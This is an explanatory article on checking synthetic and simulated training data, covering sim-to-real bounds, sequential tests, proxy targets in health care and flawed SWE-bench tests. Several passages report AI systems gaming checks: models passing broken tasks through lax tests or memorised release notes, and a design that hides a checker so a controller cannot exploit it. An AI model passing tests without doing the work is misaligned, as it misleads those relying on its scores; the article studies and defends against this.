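In the first row, the simulated inputs match the real ones perfectly. But between 4 and 6 newtons, a fifth of the range, the simulator's answer is the opposite of the real one, so any threshold's error rates in simulation and in reality add up to at least 20%.

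In the second row, the real robot uses only medium forces. Models with thresholds of 3 and 8 newtons disagree on all of these forces but on only half of the simulated ones, so d is 50%. The bound is 70%, although the actual error is 40%. In the third row, the friction is correct and the model makes no mistakes, but the bound is still 50% because it covers the worst case.

The second and third rows have identical real forces. A developer who recorded the forces but not whether the object fell would get the same data in both cases, and could not tell whether the error was 40% or zero. Unlabelled real data can therefore help estimate d, but not λ.

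Ben-David and colleagues accept this limit, noting that anyone with enough labelled real data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. They tested whether a classifier trained on reviews of one kind of product could recognise favourable reviews of another, and assumed that λ was negligible. This is plausible for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for a coat as for a book. The assumption is riskier for a simulator, which computes its targets from equations that may be wrong. The bound was also too loose to predict actual error rates. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and tested on clothing reviews, the estimated divergence alone was well above one half.

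A few labelled examples can still expose a large error. In the first row of the table, each real grip with a known outcome has a 20% chance of contradicting the model, so 14 grips would have a more than 95% chance of revealing the problem. For an error that affects one grip in a thousand, the same chance would require about 3,000 grips.

### Why matching the inputs can make things worse

Some developers try to remove the difference in inputs during training, an approach called domain adaptation. Many of these methods train a network so that its internal representations of simulated and real inputs have the same distribution. This makes d small for the representations and needs no labels for the real inputs.

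*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this goes badly wrong. The simulated inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. The real inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. Assigning everything between −½ and 1½ to class 1 is correct for both sets of inputs, so λ is zero.

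Adding 1 to every simulated input and subtracting 1 from every real one makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so d is zero. But class 1 is now above ½ in the simulation and below ½ in reality. Each input therefore has opposite labels in the two sets, and any rule's two error rates add up to 100%. A model that is perfect in simulation is always wrong in reality. Matching the inputs raised λ from 0 to 1, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the change.

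The example is artificial, but Zhao and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off. If the classes occur in different proportions in the simulated and real data, a model that matches its representations of the two cannot have a very small error on both. A developer who deliberately over-samples rare cases in a simulator creates such a difference.

More refined algorithms do not guarantee that a model trained on simulated data will work on real data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even similar inputs and an identical mapping from inputs to labels are not enough if no available model does well on both kinds of data. It also shows that reweighting the training examples to match the real inputs can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even when the two tasks look the same in all the available data.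 Unlabelled real data can still help. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings where they provably reduce the number of labelled examples needed from the original source, but only under strong assumptions about how the two kinds of data are related.

### Comparing the data directly

Liu and David point out that researchers have no common benchmark for how representative or useful synthetic data are, so each field uses its own criteria. Work on image synthesis often reports the Inception Score, for example, while healthcare uses clinical metrics. "Validated" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

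The simplest check compares summary statistics, such as means, spreads and correlations. Liu and David warn that datasets with similar statistics can have fundamentally different distributions. Suppose the gripper's simulator used 2 newtons in half of its runs and 8 in the other half, giving a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Forces spread evenly from 0 to 10 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.9. These statistics barely differ, but the simulator's set has no examples near the force at which the object starts to slip.

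A more sensitive check is to train a classifier to tell real inputs from simulated ones. Ben-David and colleagues show how to turn its errors into a measure of divergence. If the best available classifier mistakes a share a of the simulated inputs for real and a share b of the real inputs for simulated, the measure is

2 · (1 − a − b).

A classifier that guesses at random has a + b = 1, which gives a divergence of 0, while one that separates the simulated and real inputs perfectly gives a divergence of 2. A classifier that is wrong on 20% of the simulated inputs and 30% of the real ones gives a divergence of 1. In the experiments with product reviews, the loss from moving a model between products tended to be larger when the estimated divergence was larger.

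The test can err in both directions. A classifier may separate the two sets perfectly by a trace of camera noise that has no effect on the task, or it may miss a difference that matters because it is too simple or has too little data. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, whereas a guarantee would need an upper bound. The classifier also isn't given the targets, so in the first row of the gripper table it could do no better than guessing, even though the model is wrong on a fifth of real grips. Including the targets would expose the difference, but the developer would then need labelled real data again.

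*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (Espinosa-Dice, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) presents RLSyn, a model that generates patient records and receives a higher reward when a classifier labels them as real. If such a model's records later pass a similar test, that is weaker evidence that they are realistic, because the model was trained to produce records that pass.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

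A more direct test is to train a model on the synthetic set and measure its errors on labelled real examples. This can reveal wrong targets as well as unrealistic inputs, if they affect the score.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used this test to compare RLSyn with two older generators, EHRDiff and EMR-WGAN. None of the three is a simulator, but the test works the same way. One task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would die within a year, and the other was to identify type 2 diabetes from clinical and wearable-device data. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

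| Trained on records from | Death within a year | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| RLSyn | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| EHRDiff | 0.906 | 0.871 |
| EMR-WGAN | 0.764 | 0.747 |

The test clearly identifies the weakest generator, but RLSyn and EHRDiff look interchangeable. Other tests on the diabetes data found differences between them. A model trained on real records scored 0.901 on EHRDiff's synthetic records, higher than its 0.870 on real test records. Synthetic patients that are easier to classify than real ones suggest that the generator has dropped unusual cases or copied its training data. An attack that tried to identify whose records the generator had learned from was also more successful against EHRDiff (AUC 0.601) than against RLSyn (0.544). But EHRDiff preserved the correlations between features better.

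The researchers also chose the settings of RLSyn and EHRDiff to maximise the score in the table, so the score is a less independent measure of quality. Even without that tuning, the score applies to one task, one type of model and one set of real examples. If those examples include no wet nights, errors on wet nights do not affect the score.

Developers can also compare errors on matched scenes by recording real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator, and running the same model on both versions. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 10 of 100 real scenes and on 10 of the simulated versions, but only one scene is in both groups. That is the overlap expected by chance, so the simulator doesn't help predict which real scenes the detector will fail on, even though the error rates match. Examining the scenes where the detector fails on only one version can then help find the cause, such as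 reflections that the simulator left out.

Matched scenes take a lot of work to build, because someone has to measure the position of everything that matters. The rebuilt scene will also differ from the original in ways nobody noticed, so it can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the simulator or the reconstruction. And developers can match only scenes they have recorded, which excludes most of the accidents they built the simulator to study.

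### A test that uses few real examples

Often the developer only needs to know whether a synthetic set would improve a small real training set, and every further real example for testing costs money. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, propose a test that stops as soon as it has enough evidence.

The developer trains two models with the same algorithm, one on the real data alone and one on the real and synthetic data together. Both models then process the same fresh real examples. For each example, the paired difference is

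δ = (loss of the real-only model) − (loss of the model with synthetic data).

A positive δ means the synthetic data helped on this example. The null hypothesis is that the synthetic data do not help on average, so the mean δ over all real cases is zero or less.

The test treats the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets against this hypothesis, starting with 1. Before each example, the gambler chooses a stake μ from past results. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, the wealth is then multiplied by

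1 + μ · δ / 2.

With a stake of 1, the wealth grows by half when only the model with synthetic data is right, and falls by half when only the other model is right. It doesn't change when they do equally well. The expected multiplier is 1 if the synthetic data make no difference on average, and lower if they do harm. In either case, no betting strategy can be expected to make money.

Tao and colleagues reject the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 for a risk of 5%. In a fair game, no more than one gambler in twenty can be expected to reach 20, because if more did and stopped there, the average final wealth would exceed the starting wealth of 1. With a stake of 1, eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. One loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

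This guarantee holds however often the developer checks the result. With an ordinary fixed-size test, collecting more data after a disappointing result raises the risk of a false alarm above the stated 5%. The guarantee covers only a single synthetic set, so if a developer tests 20 useless sets at the 5% level, up to one will pass on average.

### The faster version and its assumptions

The direct test can be slow because the gambler has to keep the bets small, especially if a few examples could produce very large losses. Tao and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that tests the narrower hypothesis that δ is distributed symmetrically around zero, meaning the synthetic data help and harm equally often and by equal amounts.

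If this is true, randomly flipping the sign of each δ should make no difference. The program computes the average δ in a batch of real examples, then repeatedly flips the signs at random and checks whether the new average is at least as high as the original. Each time, it bets that the new average will be lower. If a batch looks unpromising, the program moves on to fresh examples with its remaining wealth.

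Tao and colleagues tried both versions on three tasks, with α set to 10% and therefore a threshold of 10. The first was an artificial classification problem. The second was scheduling data packets in a wireless network, where the synthetic data came from a digital twin with altered traffic and deadlines. The third was predicting maps of radio signal strength, with crude ray-tracing simulations as the synthetic data. They scored the maps by squared error and by how well the predicted area of good reception overlapped with the true one.

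| Task | Synthetic sets that helped | Found by the direct test | Found by the faster test |
|---|---|---|---|
| classification | 573 of 1,000 | half, after more than 1,000 examples | over half, after 500 examples |
| packet scheduling | 99 of 200 | 72%, after 144 episodes | 78%, after 88 episodes |
| radio maps, squared error | 123 of 196 | 3%, after 400 maps | 51%, after 227 maps |
| radio maps, overlap | 93 of 196 | 96%, after 40 maps | 93%, after 40 maps |

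The faster version usually needed fewer examples, and its false alarm rate always stayed below 10%, reaching 9.6% on the maps scored by squared error. It also missed about half of the useful sets on those maps, so a set that fails the test may still be useful. The two rows for radio maps use the same 196 synthetic sets, and at least 30 of them helped according to one measure but not the other, so whether a dataset is useful depends on the loss as well as the data.

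The experiments used no physical measurements. The "real" packets came from another simulated network, and the "real" maps came from more detailed ray tracing. The experiments therefore show that the statistics work, but not how much any simulator differs from the real world.

To treat a rejection by the faster test as evidence that synthetic data help, one also has to assume that they cannot make the model worse on average. Otherwise a lopsided distribution of δ could mean either harm or help. Tao and colleagues say this assumption is approximately true if the synthetic data are close enough to the real data, but whether they are close enough is much of what the developer wants to find out. In the team's own experiments, between 37% and 51% of the synthetic sets did not help by the first measure used for each task. Most of these probably did some harm, since an effect of exactly zero is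 unlikely.

The faster test can favor synthetic data that make the model worse on average. Suppose the data reduce the loss by 0.1 on 99% of examples and increase it by 20 on the other 1%, so that the average loss rises by about 0.1. A first batch of 50 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad cases. The faster test would then count 50 improvements out of 50 and indicate that the data are useful. The direct test's result would hardly change, because its bets have to allow for an increase of 20. The slower, direct test is therefore safer for a system whose rare failures are its most serious ones.

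Both versions of the test compare two models, and the better one may still be poor. A detector that used to miss 30% of pedestrians and now misses 25% passes. The improvement could also come from a shortcut that happens to work on the real examples at hand, and a lower average loss does not rule this out. Even with a lower average loss, the new model may do worse in some conditions.

### Correcting the simulator

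The most direct way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is calibration, which means adjusting the simulator until it agrees with real measurements. Liu and David mention SimTune, a system for computing networks that updates the settings of a detailed simulator using a simpler model that needs less computation.

A setting may also have to suit the learning algorithm. *A Balanced Data Diet* reduced its simulated friction from 100 because that value produced unrealistic grasps. It tried training policies at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and settled on 2 because only those policies learned reliably. The value was the lowest that worked in training, not a measurement of the real pads. At a friction of 100, a squeeze of 0.024 newtons would hold up the half-kilogram object from the earlier example. At 2, it takes 1.2 newtons. Some grips that hold in the simulator would still slip in reality if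 the real pads have a friction below 2.

Calibration can correct only the quantities that someone thought to adjust, and only under the conditions they measured. *Physical AI* cautions that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee success in untested surroundings.

### Varying what nobody knows

When developers don't know the exact friction or lighting, they can vary it from run to run, hoping that the real value falls within the range. This method is called domain randomisation. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), Sadeghi and Levine used it for navigation in 2017, and other researchers then made it popular for robots that handle objects. In one early demonstration, Tobin and colleagues trained a network on randomised synthetic images to locate real objects.

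Later versions change the ranges during training. Some widen them as the system improves, while others use real-world trials to decide which values to simulate next. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, using noisy text, temporary failures of online services and irrelevant tools instead of varied friction and light.

Randomisation also changes what the system learns. If the gripper's friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the robot cannot sense it, the force needed to hold the object varies between 3.4 and 8 newtons. A policy trained to avoid dropping things will learn to squeeze with 8 newtons every time. It will work on most real grippers, but it may crush a soft object that a well-calibrated policy would handle gently. Wider ranges can also make the task too hard to learn.

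Recent results show large benefits from randomising training images, although not all of them come from real robots. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot had to walk through a laboratory while the lighting and camera varied. It succeeded 41% of the time without randomised training images, 48% with randomised cameras, 87% with randomised lighting and 90% with both. These tests took place in a simulator and varied the same things as the training did, so they don't show that the robot would cope with the real world.

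*AffordSim* (2026) reports trials in which a real robot had to put a banana on a plate. The best of five control models, Pi 0.5, succeeded in five of ten trials when the training data varied background, lighting and object position. Without variation in position, it succeeded once. In another experiment, the researchers widened the range of positions in training but kept it at 10 centimetres in the real trials.

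| Range of positions in training | Demonstrations | Successes of Pi 0.5 in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 |

A range wider than the real one seems to help up to a point, but the number of demonstrations grew with the range, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A difference of one success in ten trials could also easily be chance.

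It is hard to predict which conditions are worth varying. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying camera position and table height produced the largest gains, both in simulation and on real robots. In *VLK*, however, lighting mattered far more than the camera. In the manipulation study, changing the background or camera position every frame, instead of once per episode, also raised real-world success by roughly 3–8%. Random variation does not always produce useful data. In the DataFarm experiments, policies trained on randomly varied, conventionally rendered images did far worse than those trained on footage from a video model.

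### Adding real data

Developers can also train on simulated and real data together. *Physical AI* cites work that combined real demonstrations with simulated data, some from scenes resembling the task and some from a wide range of other tasks. Average success on six real tasks, performed by a robot arm and a humanoid, rose from 45% to 83%.

The best weight for the real examples depends on how many there are and how much the simulated ones differ from them. Ben-David and colleagues derive it from a version of their bound. For 1,000 real and 10,000 other examples, with constants close to those of their review data, the real ones should account for about 27% of the total loss, although they make up only 9% of the data. Each real example then counts nearly four times as much as each of the others.

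With more than about 3,130 real examples, the formula gives the other data no weight, however much there is. Adding more of it reduces random error but cannot remove the bias from the difference between the two sources. That cut-off applies to a simple classifier with 1,600 features. For a large neural network, developers have to find the right mixture by experiment.

Those experiments also use up real data. Developers need labelled recordings to calibrate the simulator, train the model and test the result, and a recording used for calibration or training can no longer provide an independent test. A team that uses all its recordings for calibration and training can't measure the real error.

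## How do developers check that the targets are the ones they meant?

A recording can test a model only if its answer is correct, and the targets in a training set must be correct too. Scattered mistakes often do limited harm, because the model can still learn the right pattern from the other examples. Consistent mistakes are worse, such as when the script labelled every low pass as a landing. They can arise when a developer picks the wrong quantity to predict, when experts make up both the cases and the answers, or when a faulty program labels the examples.

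### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and training target, which outsiders rarely see.

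The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's medical costs in the next year. Cost is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the developer cares about, here the need for care. It was a reasonable choice because sick people generally have higher medical costs, insurance claims record the amounts, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

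The algorithm predicted cost well. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

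This happened because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs.

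The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was predicting, so a real predictor could not be expected to match it.

To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way except for what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest.

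| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly by the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of the targets. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

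The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it changed the target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the original target caused most of it. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. People who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are, so the true gap could be larger.

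Later human review did little to correct the error. Doctors considered patients with scores above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Invented patients

Watson for Oncology was an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018), Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that criticised its training. According to the slides, IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained it on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real patient data. Its recommendations reflected the views of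 a few specialists for each type of cancer. In one example, the system suggested treating a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding with a drug that carries a warning against use in patients with severe bleeding.

The hospital said it believed this example came from a test and did not involve a real patient. IBM replied that it had improved the system in response to clients' feedback and new evidence. It said it had issued 11 software releases in a year and added national guidelines for several cancers.

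Inventing patients is reasonable because old records are full of treatments that doctors have since abandoned. In an earlier STAT report, one of the hospital's lead trainers defended the influence of its doctors' preferences, saying they rested on vast experience. The same report described a Danish hospital that dropped the system after its own doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. This suggests that a different group of specialists would have attached different targets to the same patients, though it doesn't show which side was right.

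Whoever invents a patient for a training example also decides which complications the patient has. If nobody thinks of severe bleeding, no example includes it, and reviewing the answers will not reveal the omission. A language model that writes both prompts and answers also controls both the cases and their answers, on a much larger scale.

### Tests that reject correct programs

An automatic checker can mark millions of answers consistently, but it can also repeat the same mistake throughout. SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from open-source projects, is an example. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault. Hidden tests from the original programmer's solution then check the fix. Many of the problems had tests that could reject correct solutions, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers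 for each. In 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the review.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

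In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in a Python program that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests required features missing from the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults that the original programmer had fixed together.

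The audit did not examine the other 362 problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to them. Selecting from problems that models failed also made the audit more likely to find overly strict tests, since these cause failures. Tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to be hidden among the successes.

OpenAI initially recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, which looked for tests that were too lax as well as too strict. An automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. Language-model agents inspected these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249. The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in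 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole set. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, and memory could explain others. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, apparently from memory of the project's later release notes.

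Both benchmarks are test sets, so these faults distort scores but don't affect training. But training tasks with automatic checkers work in the same way, and there the checker's result is the target. Suppose a model makes eight working attempts at the diagram problem, but the checker accepts only the one that happens to use the name "get_annotation". The GRPO formula for reinforcement learning gives the accepted attempt a weight of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training makes seven correct solutions less likely. If the tests are too lax, an incomplete fix gets the same reward as a complete one, so training doesn't favour the complete fix.

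### Rules and boundary cases

The check that takes the least work happens before anyone labels anything. The developer writes a rule for each label and adds boundary cases (examples close to the dividing line), with the intended answer for each. For the landing detector, the rule might be that "landed" begins once all wheels have carried weight for two seconds. The boundary cases would include a bounce, a low pass, a smooth wet landing, and a touch-and-go, where the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again.

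Engineers can discuss how to label the bounce before a script labels a million examples, then use the cases they agree on to test the script. If it labels the low pass "landed", they can correct it before it produces any data.

Boundary cases can also expose a poor proxy. Two patients might have the same diagnoses and blood sugar, but one lives near a clinic and the other lives three hours away and seldom goes. If the target is need, both should have the same label, but the distant patient will probably cost less. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity because it is reliable and well measured. Comparing the two patients reveals the problem without statistics, but only if someone suspects that access to care matters.

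### Independent labels and agreement

Next, a second person labels a sample without seeing the first person's answers. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers were trained on the kinds of flaw and the difficult cases. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before using the automatic analysis, and referred disagreements for further review.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 scenes as dangerous, but only 20 of these are the same scenes. They agree on 94% of all scenes, which sounds good, although most of that is agreement that ordinary scenes are ordinary. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

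κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each marked 5% of the scenes at random would agree on 90.5% of all scenes, because 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. The observed agreement here is 0.94, so κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 60 scenes on which the two disagree often point to a gap in the written rule.

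High agreement is evidence that the labelling rule is clear, but the rule may still be the wrong one. Two accountants would agree almost perfectly on what a patient's care cost, even if cost was the wrong target. Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that labellers share. If two people each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently, they agree on 82% of examples and are both wrong on only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every example, including the 10% they get wrong.

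Shared mistakes are a particular danger when models do the labelling. Some practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed used the same model, or similar ones, both to write test data and to score the answers. One expected GPT-4 to score its own outputs higher than another model's. Human reviewers can share blind spots too. Three engineers had checked each of the 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified that turned out to be faulty.

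### Answers with a known verdict

A checker needs its own test, in which the developer runs it on answers whose correct verdict is already known. Five such answers would reveal different faults in the diagram problem:

| Answer | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| the reference solution | accept | the checker or its environment is broken |
| a working solution with different function names | accept | the tests are too strict |
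| the original code, unchanged | reject | the tests do not check the requested change |
| a fix that handles only some type hints | reject | the tests check too little |
| code that returns stored answers to the tested inputs | reject | a model could pass without solving the problem |

The first row is a common requirement, which Tan and colleagues also apply. But the original solution to the diagram problem passes its tests, since the same programmer supplied both. Only the check in the second row shows that the tests are too strict. To run that check, someone has to write a second solution without looking at the first, or collect several solutions from different models and read the ones the checker rejects.

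Hiding the checker from the agent that produces the answers also helps. In DataFarm, the system for generating robot data, one agent writes the success test and another writes the robot's controller. The second agent learns whether each attempt passed, but it cannot read the test. Before accepting the controller, the system tries it from starting positions that the agent could not practise on. Zhang and colleagues designed this to stop the controller from fitting the weaknesses of its test.

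### Damaging good examples on purpose

Developers can produce many known-bad examples by damaging accepted ones. Software engineers do this in mutation testing, where they introduce small faults into a working program to see whether its tests fail.

Zhang and colleagues apply the method to the program that compares each generated video with the simulated run it was based on. They take an accepted episode and delete, duplicate or enlarge an object, shift an event in time, swap two camera views, or change a colour. Each change must trigger the check meant to detect it. This is stricter than only requiring the program to reject the altered video, because the program could reject it for an unrelated reason and miss the same fault in another video.

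They used a similar comparison to check whether the generated videos still matched the robot's recorded actions, which serve as the targets. A program estimated how each pixel moved in the generated video and in the plain simulator video. To interpret the result, they needed one pair of videos that should match and another that should not.

| Video compared with the simulator's | Average difference in movement | Moving pixels that agree |
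|---|---|---|
| conventional rendering, which has the same motion | 3.4 pixels | 73% |
| generated video | 4.4 pixels | 65% |
| generated video, compared with the simulator half a second later | 8.8 pixels | 41% |

Even identical motion gives only 73% agreement, because changes in appearance confuse the estimate. The generated videos' 65% would look poor without that first row, but it is clearly closer to the matching case than to the mismatched one. However, half a second is a large error for a robot hand, and these figures do not show whether the measure would detect an error of a tenth of a second.

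Deliberate damage tests a checker only against faults that someone has thought of. When Zhang and colleagues tried other coding agents in the same system, one run produced five drum-beating episodes that passed review. The review had not tested joint speed, and a later check found that the robot's joints exceeded their speed limit in four of the five. In a run with a different agent, a reviewer rejected the first five drum episodes for this defect. The team can now add a speed check, but it would not catch other faults that no one has thought of.

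### Searching for mislabelled examples

For a large set, a model can help find labels that may be wrong. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them, and has it predict the labels in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every example from a model that did not train on it. People then review the examples where a model confidently predicted a different label.

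This works well for isolated mistakes. If a script labels 20 of 1,000 low passes as "landed" and the rest correctly, the model will usually predict "in air" for all of them, so the 20 wrong labels stand out. If the script labels all 1,000 as "landed", the model learns to predict "landed" too, and its predictions match the wrong labels. The search would also have missed the problem with using cost as a target for health care, because the recorded costs were accurate.

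Automatically deleting every suspicious example is risky because it would remove rare cases that the developer worked to include. For example, a model trained mostly on smooth flights would flag a smooth wet landing as an error even when its label is correct. A person should decide whether each flagged example is mislabeled or merely unusual.

To find a consistent error, the developer needs something to compare the target with. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* revisits the problem of cost and need using AEquity, a method based on how readily a model learns each target for different groups of patients. The paper compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets, and reports that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, was enough to identify the least biased one. But the developer must already have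 included the better target among the candidates.

### What reading a sample can show

Developers use these methods less often than one might hope. The practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed relied mostly on spot-checks. One looked at examples every few weeks and often found that the model had not followed its instructions. Members of the same team sometimes judged the data differently. Another practitioner had no method for checking the data and considered only whether it was useful in later work. A few did more, asking doctors or other specialists to review small sets, or training a model on a small sample to see whether it helped.

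Several practitioners used a model to score answers and did not at first think of the scores as data, although a score is a target like any other. Some could not say what good data would look like, especially when they had no real examples to compare it with. Deadlines also got in the way of validation. One practitioner said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" because everything was urgent.

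Reading examples can still provide evidence if the developer chooses them at random and records the result. If 1% of all examples are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. A developer who reads 300 random examples and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 1%. If no errors are found in n examples, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

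| Random examples read, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The 10,000 possible errors could all fall in one condition. If wet-night landings make up 1% of a million examples, every one of them could have the wrong label. A random sample of 300 would contain three such landings on average, and none 4.9% of the time. To check that condition, the developer has to draw a separate sample from it. Reading 300 examples from each of 20 conditions, or 6,000 in all, takes 100 hours at a minute each.

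The table's figures also hold only if readers notice every error. If readers notice only half and find none in 300 examples, the error rate could still be as high as 2%. The developer can measure the share of errors that readers notice by planting damaged examples among the ones they read and counting how many the readers find. The same limits apply to an automatic checker, which could catch all of 30 randomly damaged episodes and still miss almost 10% of similar damage.

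Finally, the examples have to be independent. If 300 frames come from ten simulated landings, and the labelling script gets either all or none of the frames in a landing right, the developer has checked only ten cases. Even if the developer finds no errors, up to 26% of landings could still have the wrong labels.

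## Why can a model pass every held-out test and still have learned another function?

A model can learn the wrong function from a simulated dataset even if every target in the dataset is correct. Let S be the set of all inputs that the generator can produce. If a learned function g agrees with the intended function f* everywhere in S, it has zero error on the training set and on any held-out test from the same generator, whatever it does outside S. Generating more examples cannot separate g from f*, because the new examples also come from S. A held-out test can detect memorisation of the training examples, but not a wrong rule that matches f* throughout S.

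### Braking for shadows

Suppose a driving simulator draws a shadow under every pedestrian and nowhere else, and a network has to learn when to brake. The simulator produces only the first two scenes in the table, and four rules give the right answer for both.

| Scene | In the simulator | Brake for pedestrians | Brake for shadows | Brake for either | Brake only for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
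| pedestrian with shadow | yes | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| empty road, no shadow | yes | drive on | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| pedestrian without shadow | no | brake | drive on | brake | drive on |
| shadow without pedestrian | no | drive on | brake | brake | drive on |

A network that has learned "brake for shadows" can score perfectly in a simulator where pedestrians, and only pedestrians, cast shadows. If 40% of real pedestrians cast no visible shadow, because the sky is overcast or the street is dark, the network will miss all of them. Testing a network on pedestrians without shadows is not enough to identify its rule, because one that brakes for them may have learned "brake for pedestrians or shadows", and would then also brake for the shadow of a lamp post.

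*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar example with pictures of stars and moons. A network can tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by their position in the picture. People normally go by shape, but a standard fully connected network learned to go by position. Varying the sizes would rule out counting pixels, but a rule based on position would still work.

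### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

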